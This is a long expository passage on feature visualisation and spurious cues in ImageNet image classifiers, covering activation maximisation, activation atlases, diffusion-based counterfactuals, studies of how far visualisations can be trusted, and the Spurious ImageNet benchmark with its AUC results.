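Without constraints, activation maximisation on an ordinary classifier mostly produces noise. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the results as full of meaningless fine-grained patterns that the network responds to strongly, and relates them to adversarial examples. As in an adversarial attack, many tiny pixel changes add up to a strong response. Part of the noise also comes from layers that skip pixels or pool neighbouring values, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

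A penalty on the size of the pixel values doesn't solve this. Four pixels in a row with values 0, 1, 0, 1 have the same sum of squares as four with values 0, 0, 1, 1. Total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, is 3 for the first row and 1 for the second, so penalising it favours smooth images but also discourages real edges.

Olah and colleagues sort the remedies by how strongly they constrain the image. Penalties on fine detail, such as total variation or blurring, are relatively weak. Random shifts, rotations and size changes constrain it more, and even small ones are very effective. Most of the article's images took 2,560 steps, each with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%. The strongest constraint is a second model that has learned what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic images, but it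 can be unclear which parts come from the classifier and which from the second model.

That uncertainty is a serious problem when looking for spurious cues. A model of real photographs might add an arm to a dumbbell because the two often appear together in its own training data, even if the classifier ignores arms. Weaker constraints avoid this risk. Olah and colleagues argue similarly for optimising images instead of looking through the training photographs that most excite a neuron. If all of those photographs contain both a bird and a feeder, we can't tell from them which one excites the neuron, but optimisation can separate the cause from something that merely accompanies it.

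A single optimised image can still give too narrow a view of what a neuron responds to. An image for one neuron seemed to show the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the researchers optimised several images together and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mainly to fur texture. It also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars.

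### Why adversarially robust networks give clearer images

Adversarial training removes much of the noise by changing the network itself. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks with and without it, then maximised single features in the last layer before the class scores, using no regulariser. The standard network produced images that looked meaningless or much like the starting image, while the adversarially trained network produced recognisable patterns such as stripes. In the adversarially trained network, the same feature gave the same kind of pattern from different starting images, and test photographs that strongly activated a feature also contained its pattern.

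A robust network is trained to keep its output stable under small changes to the image, so an optimiser can't raise a feature's activation much by adding faint noise. It has to make large, coherent changes, which people can see.

In a second experiment, Engstrom and colleagues altered one photograph to make its last-layer features match those of another. With a standard network, they could do this with changes almost invisible to the eye. With a robust network, they could get close only by making changes much larger than those used in its training, and the altered photograph came to resemble the other one.

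Clear images from a robust network show the cues that network uses, not those used by the standard network it replaces. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training often makes networks rely more on backgrounds, so a cue that stands out in a robust network's images may matter less in a standard network.

### The activation atlas and the baseball

A network has too many combinations of features to visualise one at a time. Shan Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, made a map of the combinations that real photographs produce. (This is a different Carter from the one who studied sufficient pixel subsets.) They built it for GoogLeNet in four steps:

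1. Run a million ImageNet training photographs through the network, and record the activations of one layer at one random position in each.
2. Arrange these million lists of numbers on a flat map, with similar ones close together.
3. Divide the map into a grid, average the activations in each cell, and optimise an image to match the average.
4. Estimate which class each cell supports. If h is a list of activations, its effect on class c is roughly h · ∇_h logit_c, the activations multiplied by how quickly the logit rises with each of them.

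The map of one middle layer has a region of people, although ImageNet has very few classes for people. Cells in that region support classes of things that people use or wear, such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". The arm on the dumbbell fits this pattern.

Shan Carter and colleagues also used the atlas to compare similar classes. Among the cells that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale", one looked like the red stitching on a baseball. When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified the image as "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it classified the image as "baseball".

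This is a false positive that the researchers predicted from the atlas. Baseballs rarely appear with sharks, but the researchers think the same detector responds to red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, so the baseball resembles a core feature. Noodles are closer to a spurious cue. They appeared in the atlas cells that contributed more to "wok" than to "frying pan", and the researchers suspect that more of the training pictures of woks contained noodles. Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan lowered the "frying pan" score, but by less than the earlier patches had lowered the scores for the original labels.

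For a larger test, they pasted ten such patches into 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The label changed to the predicted one in about two out of five photographs, or about half when they chose the best corner and size for each. They also compared the patches with random noise to check that the patches weren't simply covering the original object.

They had looked for promising comparisons and tested only one network, so these rates don't indicate how common such errors are. The photographs also still contained a whale or a pan, so the test shows that a patch can change which of two similar classes the network chooses, but not that noodles alone would produce the answer "wok". The noodle cells strongly supported "carbonara", so a plate of noodles might well get that label instead.

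### Realistic images from diffusion models

Newer tools combine the classifier with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. The generator keeps the picture realistic while the classifier steers what appears in it. Researchers can use these tools to change mainly one feature of a photograph and see whether the classifier's label changes.

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, look for a small, realistic change to a photograph that makes the classifier choose another class. They add noise to the photograph, then use a diffusion model to remove it in steps. Each step also moves the picture towards the target class and back towards the original. The diffusion model has no information about classes, so they need a classifier to guide the picture towards the target class.

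The diffusion model alone did not prevent adversarial noise. When an ordinary classifier steered the process, the picture hardly changed, yet the classifier could still assign the target class high confidence. The method therefore uses the gradient of an adversarially robust network, rotated where necessary to lie within 30 degrees of the ordinary classifier's gradient. A small step at 30 degrees to the ordinary classifier's gradient still raises that classifier's score about 87% (cos 30°) as much as an equal step along the gradient.

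This made the changes visible, but the pictures may partly show the robust network's features rather than the ordinary classifier's cues.

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, removed the need for a robust network. They leave the pixels alone and optimise the inputs of the diffusion model, namely its starting noise z and the numbers c that encode its text prompt. If G(z, c) is the finished picture and φ_n the activation of neuron n, the objective is

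max over z and c of φ_n(G(z, c))

In a user study, people judged 76% of the pictures made with this method to be realistic, compared with 40% for the earlier one.

Researchers applied DeepDream to neurons that Singla and Feizi had labelled as spurious. Maximising the activation of one such neuron for "fiddler crab" added sand to a photograph of a crab, and minimising it removed the sand. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly, although the crab hardly changed. This isolates the cue much better than the dumbbell images do, but the photograph still contained a crab.

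Another test started with photographs of a fireboat and an alligator. The researchers altered each one to maximise a combination of features that Neuhaus and colleagues had linked to a harmful cue. The surface of the water changed, and the classifier labelled both images "great white shark", although the fireboat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark had appeared. This comes close to the test that the dumbbell post lacked, though for a different class.

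Generated pictures can still contain invisible patterns that affect the classifier, so real photographs are a useful check. Augustin and colleagues used them to check CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with the text of each class name. They generated pictures that CLIP labelled confidently but a standard classifier did not, then searched a large online collection for similar photographs. CLIP labelled real photographs of waffles "waffle iron" and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". They attribute these errors mostly to the wording of the class names, so the cause differs from that of the feeder error.

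### Tools of 2025 and 2026

Recent tools still use activation maximisation, often with new targets. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to features that a second network extracts from a classifier's activity. It penalises large pixel values and total variation, and randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies activation maximisation to features inside a diffusion model. The images produced from early layers resemble those from older image classifiers.

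Researchers still disagree about which constraint to use. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises text prompts for a diffusion model, and its tests include 15 ImageNet classes for which Singla and Feizi's dataset marks all five main features as spurious. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that reducing an image to a prompt loses information, and that hand-made regularisers can introduce biases from outside the network. It proposes EnergyDPS instead.

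*Probing the Probes* (2025) uses optimised images to compare two methods of finding the direction in a network's activations that corresponds to a concept such as "boat". The first method fits a small classifier to the activations, and the second uses outlines of the object. The images for the first method contained more of the usual background, with more water around boats, road around cars, and grass or hay around horses.

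## How far can feature visualisations be trusted?

The arms in the dumbbell images are evidence of how the network processes photographs only if it processes optimised images in much the same way. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption, first on networks they had deliberately altered and then on an ordinary one. They also proved that knowing which image excites a unit most isn't enough to guarantee a correct prediction of how the unit responds to other images. A unit is a single neuron, or a channel of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the picture.

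### Changing the pictures but not the behaviour

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisation without changing how the unit responds to the relevant test images. To show this is possible, they added units to Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet). One distinguished photographs from the synthetic images that arise during optimisation. The others let the network respond normally to photographs but gave the optimiser a different pattern to maximise. The visualisation of a unit that responded to feathers in photographs could then show a donut, and the researchers could even make visualisations show the Mona Lisa.

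When researchers altered the visualisations of the whole last layer, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. It fell slightly because the added detector was right 99.49% of the time. With another method, they gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical visualisations without changing accuracy. This method works because optimised images excite units much more strongly than any photograph does, so an added unit can stay inactive for photographs and become active only during optimisation.

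The result matters more for outside audits than for the dumbbell images, since nobody suspects the engineers who made those images of tampering with their network. A company could hide a network's behaviour from an inspector who relied on visualisations. The result also shows that a unit's visualisation can be completely unrelated to its normal behaviour.

### A check on an unaltered network

Geirhos and colleagues examined an unaltered Inception-V1 to find out whether feature visualisations can also misrepresent how ordinary networks process photographs. They visualised the units of the last layer because each corresponds to a known class. If a visualisation of "cat" contains what the network uses to recognise cats in photographs, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as those photographs do.

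They compared images with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks a layer's units from least to most active for each image and measures how well two rankings agree. For each layer, let s_same be the typical correlation between two photographs of the same class, s_diff the correlation between photographs of different classes, and s_vis the correlation between a visualisation and photographs of its class. They rescaled the results so that s_same becomes 1 and s_diff becomes 0:

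score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

If the three correlations were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.35, for example, the score would be 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25.

Through the first two thirds of the layers, the real scores were close to zero, meaning that the activity produced by a visualisation of "cat" was about as similar to the activity for cats as to the activity for airplanes or pizzas. The scores rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same results.

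Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges, but they also found low scores in layers that respond to more complex patterns. They conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. That is a strong conclusion to draw from this measure, because the correlation covers every unit in a layer, including units that matter little for the class. An image that showed only the decisive features could score low because it left out much of what photographs of a class share, such as the floor of a gym. The experiment also covers just one network and one visualisation method. Even so, the low scores are a good reason not to assume that a pattern in a visualisation has the same effect in a photograph.

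### What a maximum leaves open

Even a visualisation that passed this check would reveal only which image excites a unit most. Take two invented units that respond to arms and dumbbells, where each object has a strength between 0 and 1:

unit A = 0.1 · arm + 0.9 · dumbbell

unit B = 0.9 · arm + 0.1 · dumbbell

| Picture | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither object | 0 | 0 |
| Arm alone | 0.1 | 0.9 |
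| Dumbbell alone | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Arm holding a dumbbell | 1 | 1 |

Both units have the same highest response, to an arm holding a dumbbell, and the same lowest response, to a picture with neither object. A person who knows only these extremes can't tell the units apart. The safest guess for either unit's response to an arm alone is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.4 for both, and any guess that is better for one is worse for the other.

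Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this. Without knowing anything else about a unit, we can always guess that its response to a new image is halfway between its minimum and maximum, and the error is then at most half the range. According to the theorem, no way of interpreting the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit, another one exists with the same extremes for which the interpretation is wrong by at least that much. The researchers considered several kinds of prior knowledge about the unit:

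| What we know about the unit | Can we predict its response, even roughly? | Can we tell if the response is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a trained neural network | No | No |
| Its response changes no faster than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight-line function of one input | Yes | Yes |
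| It always gives the same response | Yes | Yes |

In practice, visualisation methods also penalise some images, which can make the visualisation more informative. With the penalty used earlier for the invented hummingbird classifier, features appear in proportion to their weights, so unit A's image would mostly show a dumbbell and unit B's mostly an arm. But this works only because both units are simple weighted sums of visible objects, unlike most units in a deep network.

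The logit for "dumbbell" could resemble either unit, so the published images can't settle whether an arm alone would produce the label.

### How well people predict a unit's response

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but trained networks may rarely behave as badly as its worst cases allow. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how much visualisations help people in practice. Participants saw reference images that activated a channel of Inception-V1 strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were synthetic images from Olah and colleagues' method in some trials and ImageNet photographs in others.

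The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with visualisations and 92% with photographs, where chance is 50%. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people included a harder condition, in which the only reference was one strongly activating image. Accuracy in that condition was 65% with a visualisation and 73% with a photograph. People with experience of neural networks did no better than others, and channels the researchers had picked for their clear visualisations gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones.

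This test is fairly easy because the two new photographs came from the extremes of the channel's responses. It therefore gives little information about medium responses, which a spurious cue may well produce. Photographs may also help people for the wrong reason. If a channel responds to feeders, the photographs that activate it most may all include hummingbirds, and so may the correct answer. A participant could then choose correctly by matching the birds, without noticing the feeder.

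In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used a more direct test of whether people understand what causes a channel to activate. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered a 90 × 90 pixel square in each. In one copy, the square covered the area where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, the area where it reduced it least. Participants chose the copy they thought would activate the channel more.

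People were right about 68% of the time with visualisations and 60% with no reference images. They scored 66% or 67% with ordinary photographs, with a mixture of photographs and visualisations, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Visualisations therefore gave people some information about what mattered, but no measurable advantage over photographs. Researchers had promoted visualisations as a way to separate causes from things that merely accompany them. The task may also be hard with any reference images, since even pointing out the most important patch did not help people more than the other images did.

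Later work found a flaw in the format that Borowski and colleagues used. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) had applied the format to nine models and concluded that neither larger models nor larger datasets made units easier to interpret. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated trials for two of these models, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the feature. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently because the weakly activating images let them rule out one of the answers.

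The same effect may have raised the 82% and 92% results in Borowski and colleagues' main experiment. It can't explain the difference between 65% and 73%, because participants in that condition saw no weakly activating images. Participants in the test with covered squares didn't see any either.

Colin and colleagues asked people to click where they expected a feature to occur in a new photograph, or to describe the feature in words. Participants saw a visualisation, nine photographs and heat maps together, so the results don't show how much the visualisation alone helped. They do suggest that people can be too sure of what they see. Of six vision transformers, people described DINOv2's features most confidently, but they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about what they were.

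### Units that respond to several things

Some units, called polysemantic, respond to several apparently unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cites a neuron in Inception-V1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If cats excite such a neuron slightly more than cars do, an optimiser could produce a cat every time, and a person would have no reason to suspect that the neuron also responds to cars. Olah and colleagues' technique of optimising several different images together makes this less likely.

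The usual explanation for these neurons is superposition, in which a network stores features so that they overlap. Superposition may also contribute to adversarial examples. One remedy is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break a layer's activity into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that this split some polysemantic neurons into features with a clearer single meaning.

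In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition in image classifiers, including examples that Cammarata had helped to find. Cammarata attributes the confusing units in Inception-V1 to flaws in the network's design and to weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after changes to the design that kept the same size and training data. Cammarata suggests that a neuron usually starts with one pattern and extends to related ones during training. According to a news article, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a neuron that responds to both cats and cars is responding to a V shape that both contain.

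In the same essay, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a language model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. These figures can't be applied to image classifiers.

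Cammarata describes the essay as informal and its main claim as a working hypothesis. According to the news article, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. The dumbbell images and the human studies also did not use the improved network, and Cammarata found that the original design still produces messy units when retrained.

Clearer units would make spurious cues easier to find, but would not stop a classifier from using them. A unit could respond only to feeders and still add too much to the score for "hummingbird". Even if the V-shape explanation is right, a person who saw only cat faces in the visualisation might not predict that the neuron also responds to cars.

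### Newer visualisation methods

A network can fail to give even an optimised image the intended label. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) fed class visualisations back into a ResNet-50. The network gave the intended label to only 21.3% of images from a standard method based on Olah and colleagues' work, and to 29.4% from MACO, a later refinement. Both methods are designed to raise the logit of the intended class, but the images apparently also contained features that raised other logits more.

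VITAL instead records how strongly each channel responds across a set of real photographs, then changes the synthetic image until its activations have a similar distribution. It compares the two distributions by sorting both sets of activations and matching them in order, from highest to lowest. The ResNet-50 correctly labelled 99.9% of the resulting images. CLIP, which played no part in producing them, labelled 66.6% correctly, compared with 69.1% of real photographs and 12.9% of MACO's images. Participants in a 58-person study also found VITAL's images easier to recognise.

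A realistic visualisation can mislead someone looking for spurious cues. VITAL matches its visualisation of a class to random photographs of that class. If most photographs of dumbbells show an arm, the visualisation could show one too, even if the classifier ignores arms. Görgün and colleagues recognise a similar problem for units inside the network, where grass might appear in the visualisation of a bird's beak. They reduce it by giving more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen unit, but the method used to estimate those contributions is related to heat maps and can itself be wrong.

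With this weighting, the units most relevant to "pineapple" included some that respond to collections of fruit, which are common in the training photographs. A collection of fruit is a plausible spurious cue, though the experiment did not test whether a bowl of other fruit is enough to produce the label. VITAL would probably also do well on Geirhos and colleagues' similarity check, partly because it is designed to match activations from real photographs.

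Another approach is to stop looking only at the strongest response. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes drawing images with a probability proportional to

p(x) · e^(β · s(x))

where p(x) is how common an image is among natural images, s(x) is the unit's activation, and β controls the preference for strong activation. Suppose images with an activation of 3 are 100 times as common as images with an activation of 5. If β is 1, the preference for stronger activation multiplies the chance of the rarer images by e², or about 7, so most samples still have an activation of 3. If β is 3, the factor is e⁶, or about 400, and the stronger images are four times as common. Samples at several values of β could therefore show moderate responses as well as extreme ones, which a single maximum can't do. The paper tests its method on DINOv3, an image model trained without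 labels.

*LINE* (2026) visualises features without using gradients. It searches through verbal concepts, generates images of them, and keeps those that activate a neuron most. Its images often activate neurons less than images from a gradient-based method, which the paper attributes to that method's use of patterns that people can't describe. But LINE failed to find a feature for graduation clothing because its search started from ImageNet class names, none of which was related to the feature. It could miss spurious cues for the same reason, since many of them, including bird feeders, have no class of their own.

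In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao and Wang (2026) use an image generator to produce realistic images without optimising each one separately. They applied the method to artificial networks and to brain scans of people's visual cortex, and report that it controls activations more strongly and produces more realistic images than a recent alternative. As with other generators, some details in the images may not come from the network under study.

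### Finding suspects and testing them

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend visualisation for exploring a network, but not for confirming a hypothesis. They advise combining it with other evidence, such as the photographs that activate a unit. Even this combination can mislead, because other researchers have shown that someone with access to a network can manipulate which photographs activate a unit.

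Shan Carter and colleagues got the idea of the baseball from their activation atlas, then tested it on a photograph.

Visualisations are less useful for showing that a classifier does not use a cue, because an optimised image can omit a cue that the classifier does use. Even if no arm had appeared in the dumbbell images, the classifier might still have labelled a photograph of an arm as a dumbbell.

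## Which ImageNet classes can be triggered by a cue alone?

Networks assign at least 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 class labels to photographs that show a cue but no object of the class. Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 such photographs for each of these classes, and at least two of four networks misclassified each photograph. One of the classes is "dumbbell", so networks do find dumbbells in photographs without one, as the DeepDream images of 2015 suggested. However, these networks are newer, and the cue may be something other than an arm.

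### A search by single neurons

Singla and Feizi had earlier searched for spurious cues, without testing whether they were harmful. They used an adversarially robust ResNet-50, because its neurons are easier to visualise than those of a standard network. For each class, they multiplied each neuron's average value by its weight in the class's logit and picked the five neurons with the largest products. Crowd workers saw the five images that activated each neuron most, along with heat maps and copies altered to activate it further. Five workers judged whether each neuron responded to the object itself or to something else, and the majority decided. The workers classed 160 of the 1,160 neurons as spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one.

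The researchers then added noise to the regions that these neurons respond to and measured how much it reduced the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50, which was 95.4% for drakes. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Every picture contained a drake, so the test shows that the network relies on water to recognise drakes, but it doesn't show whether the network would report a drake from water alone.

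*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the search to all 1,000 classes, with five neurons per class. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 neurons to be spurious. These neurons came from 357 classes, and in 15 classes workers judged all five to be spurious.

### Splitting a logit into components

A single neuron may respond to both a bird and a feeder, so Neuhaus and colleagues searched for combinations of neurons instead. Their method starts from the usual sum for a logit. For class k, let ψ_k(x) be the list of products w_kj · φ_j(x), one for each neuron. The logit f_k(x) is the total of this list plus the constant b_k. The method divides that total differently:

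1. Average the lists over all training images of the class, which gives ψ̄_k.
2. Use principal component analysis (PCA) on the deviations ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k. This finds the direction v_1 along which the images differ most, then the direction v_2 at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on.
3. Measure how far each image's deviation extends along each direction: c_l(x) = ⟨ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k, v_l⟩, where the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results.
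4. Multiply c_l(x) by s_l, the total of the entries of v_l, to get the direction's contribution to the logit: α_l(x) = s_l · c_l(x).

Since the deviation is the sum of its parts along all the directions, the logit becomes

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + (total of ψ̄_k) + b_k

The last two terms are the same for every image. Neuhaus and colleagues call the directions neural PCA components.

Take an invented "hummingbird" class with two neurons, a constant of zero and four training photographs. The last row is a new photograph.

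| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | α₁ | α₂ | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird at a feeder | 4.5 | 6.0 | +3.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Bird, no feeder | 1.5 | 2.0 | −3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Bird facing left, part of a feeder | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0 | +0.2 | 7.2 |
| Bird facing right, part of a feeder | 2.2 | 4.6 | 0 | −0.2 | 6.8 |
| Feeder alone | 3.6 | 4.8 | +1.4 | 0 | 8.4 |

The training average is (3, 4), which adds 7 to every logit. The photographs differ most along v₁ = (0.6, 0.8), whose entries add up to 1.4. The bird at a feeder deviates from the average by (1.5, 2), so c₁ = 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.5, and α₁ = 1.4 × 2.5 = 3.5. Both neurons respond more when there is a feeder, but each also varies with the direction the bird faces. The first component separates these two effects. A bird without a feeder gets a negative α₁ because the components measure differences from the class average. In this example,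 a feeder without a bird scores higher than a bird without a feeder.

### From 128 components to 322 cues

Neuhaus and colleagues also used an adversarially robust ResNet50, whose 2,048 neurons give 2,048 components per class. They kept the 128 components along which the training images varied most. For each one, they started from a plain grey image and changed it in 200 small steps to raise α_l, with a limit on the total change. They then kept the ten components whose final images produced the highest confidence for the class.

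Starting from a grey image makes this a better test for harm than altering a training photograph, which may already contain the object. If the optimisation produces a feeder but no bird, and the network classifies the image as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder alone is probably enough to trigger the class.

A machine learning researcher looked at the ten images for each class, the five training photographs with the highest α_l, and heat maps for all of them. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the optimised image mainly showed something other than the object, the five photographs all contained that thing, and the heat maps mostly highlighted it or other areas off the object. The researcher marked 337 components, spending about 45 seconds per class, or about 13 hours in total. A second person checked them, and removing those the two disagreed on left 322 cues in 233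 classes.

That is about half the 630 that Singla and colleagues reported, mainly because the criteria were stricter. Singla and colleagues counted any spurious feature that three of five workers recognised, whether or not it could trigger the label alone. The searches also used different robust networks, and one covered five neurons per class while the other covered ten components.

The longer list still missed many harmful cues. Singla and Feizi reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues later tested with photographs, including "hummingbird", "koala" and "freight car". To compare the methods fairly, Neuhaus and colleagues computed components for Singla and Feizi's network. The feeder appeared among the top five components for "hummingbird" but not among the top five neurons. Individual neurons often duplicate each other. For "badger", three of the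 top five neurons had the same top five photographs. For "groom", four neurons had very similar photographs, but workers labeled three of them spurious and one core, in some cases by a vote of three to two.

Newer searches need less access to the network or work on other architectures. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) needs only the classifier's output probabilities. A language model writes a description, a diffusion model turns it into a picture, and the language model revises the description based on the probability the classifier gives the target class. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces features through every layer of a vision transformer and uses them to find and reduce spurious correlations in ImageNet classifiers.

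### Testing the cues with real photographs

To find cue-only photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the nine million pictures in Open Images, a public collection, by α_l. For the cues they studied most closely, they examined the top 625 pictures that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept a picture if it didn't contain the object and three ordinary networks (ResNeXt101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B) also assigned it to the class. The number of pictures left ranged from 77 for "hummingbird" to 179 for "freight car". Many of the "hummingbird" pictures showed red flowers, since Open Images has few pictures of hummingbird feeders, so the researchers also searched Flickr for feeders.

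All four networks labelled graffiti as "freight car" in pictures with no train, and eucalyptus and other plants as "koala" in pictures with no koala. They also labelled a grasshopper among leaves as "koala", although ImageNet has a "grasshopper" class. Jets of water triggered the label "fireboat", including in pictures of fountains.

The test set, Spurious ImageNet, contains 75 pictures of each of 100 cues, with each cue taken from a different class. Two people had to agree that a picture showed the cue and not the object. The researchers relaxed the other condition, requiring only two of the four networks to give the wrong label. Because the pictures were selected for these errors, error rates on the set are much higher than they would be on randomly chosen pictures of feeders or graffiti.

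The researchers collected ten pictures each of hummingbird feeders, US flags, and buildings along canals, without using any network to select them. The robust ResNet50 labelled six of the feeder pictures "hummingbird", seven of the flag pictures "flagpole", and eight of the canal pictures "gondola". Thirty pictures are too few to estimate precise error rates, but they show that the errors don't depend on picking out unusual photographs.

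MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-wise Spurious Feature Generation*, measured how often four networks mislabeled Spurious ImageNet pictures from six classes. Three of the networks had not been used to select the pictures: two standard ResNet-50s with different published weights, and ViT-B, a vision transformer.

| Class and cue | ResNet-50, version 1 | ResNet-50, version 2 | Robust ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
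|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird: feeder, red flowers | 60% | 37% | 93% | 33% |
| Freight car: graffiti | 73% | 89% | 99% | 83% |
| Fireboat: water jet | 67% | 68% | 64% | 45% |
| Gondola: houses, river | 49% | 73% | 99% | 51% |
| Flagpole: US flag | 95% | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| Koala: plants | 48% | 51% | 48% | 39% |

The cues transfer between networks, but to different degrees. Flags caused false positives in all four networks almost every time, while feeders and flowers caused them in the vision transformer in a third of pictures. The two ResNet-50s differ by more than 20 points on "hummingbird" and "gondola", despite having the same design.

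MaungMaung and colleagues also looked at what makes the "hummingbird" cue work. A red flower produced the label, but neither the same flower in another colour nor a backpack with the red flower's style transferred onto it did. The hummingbird cue therefore seems to be a combination of colour and shape, which may explain why red feeders with flower-like parts trigger the label.

### Scoring a network's reliance on cues

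Neuhaus and colleagues summarised each network's performance with the AUC, or area under the curve. For a given class, this is the chance that a randomly chosen picture of the object gets a higher probability for the class than a randomly chosen cue-only picture. In an invented example, three hummingbird pictures get probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 for "hummingbird", and two cue-only pictures of feeders get 0.70 and 0.30. The hummingbird picture has the higher probability in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A network that ignored the cue should reach an AUC of 1, because none of the cue-only pictures contains the object.

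The mean AUC over the 100 classes was 0.630 for the robust ResNet50. For most of the ordinary networks that the researchers highlighted, trained only on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet, it ranged from 0.803 for ConvNeXt-L to 0.882 for VOLO-D5, a transformer. Their longer list includes lower scores, such as 0.748 for a ResNet101.

Selection may explain part of the robust network's low score, since its components determined which pictures the researchers looked at. The network is also less accurate in general, labeling only 57.4% of ordinary ImageNet test pictures correctly, and low probabilities for real hummingbirds reduce the AUC as much as high probabilities for feeders do. Selection seems to have mattered less for ordinary networks. ConvNeXt-B, which was used to help choose the pictures, scored 0.802, almost the same as the larger ConvNeXt-L, which was not.

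The robust network's AUC was far below its average for some classes, including "bookshop" (0.332), "flagpole" (0.279) and "Band Aid" (0.246). An AUC below 0.5 means that cue-only pictures usually scored higher for the class than pictures of the object. For example, the network typically gave a picture of a shopfront a higher "bookshop" score than it gave a picture of a bookshop.

A high AUC can also be misleading, because it compares probabilities and doesn't take the final label into account. If every real quill gets a probability of 0.95 and every page of handwriting gets 0.80, the AUC is 1, but the network still labels every page "quill". A version of ConvNeXt-L trained on a larger dataset had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", but it gave that label to more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting. For "puck", the AUC was 0.69, and every cue-only picture got the wrong label. The puck is often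 tiny or invisible in ImageNet's photographs of ice hockey, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned what a puck looks like.

The type of network made no consistent difference to these scores, but Singla and colleagues tested 42 models and found that transformers were more sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks were. They added noise to pictures that contained the object, so they measured how much a network's performance drops when a cue is damaged. This can differ from how readily the cue produces a label by itself.

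### Do larger training sets help?

ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, including bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. Networks trained on it relied less on the cues. Some were then fine-tuned, or trained further, on the standard 1,000 classes, which replaced the larger set of labels.

| Network | 1,000 classes only | ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned on 1,000 classes | ImageNet-21k only |
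|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

The pattern has exceptions. Two Swin transformers scored only 0.808 and 0.820 with the ImageNet-21k labels, and improved to 0.877 and 0.898 after fine-tuning.

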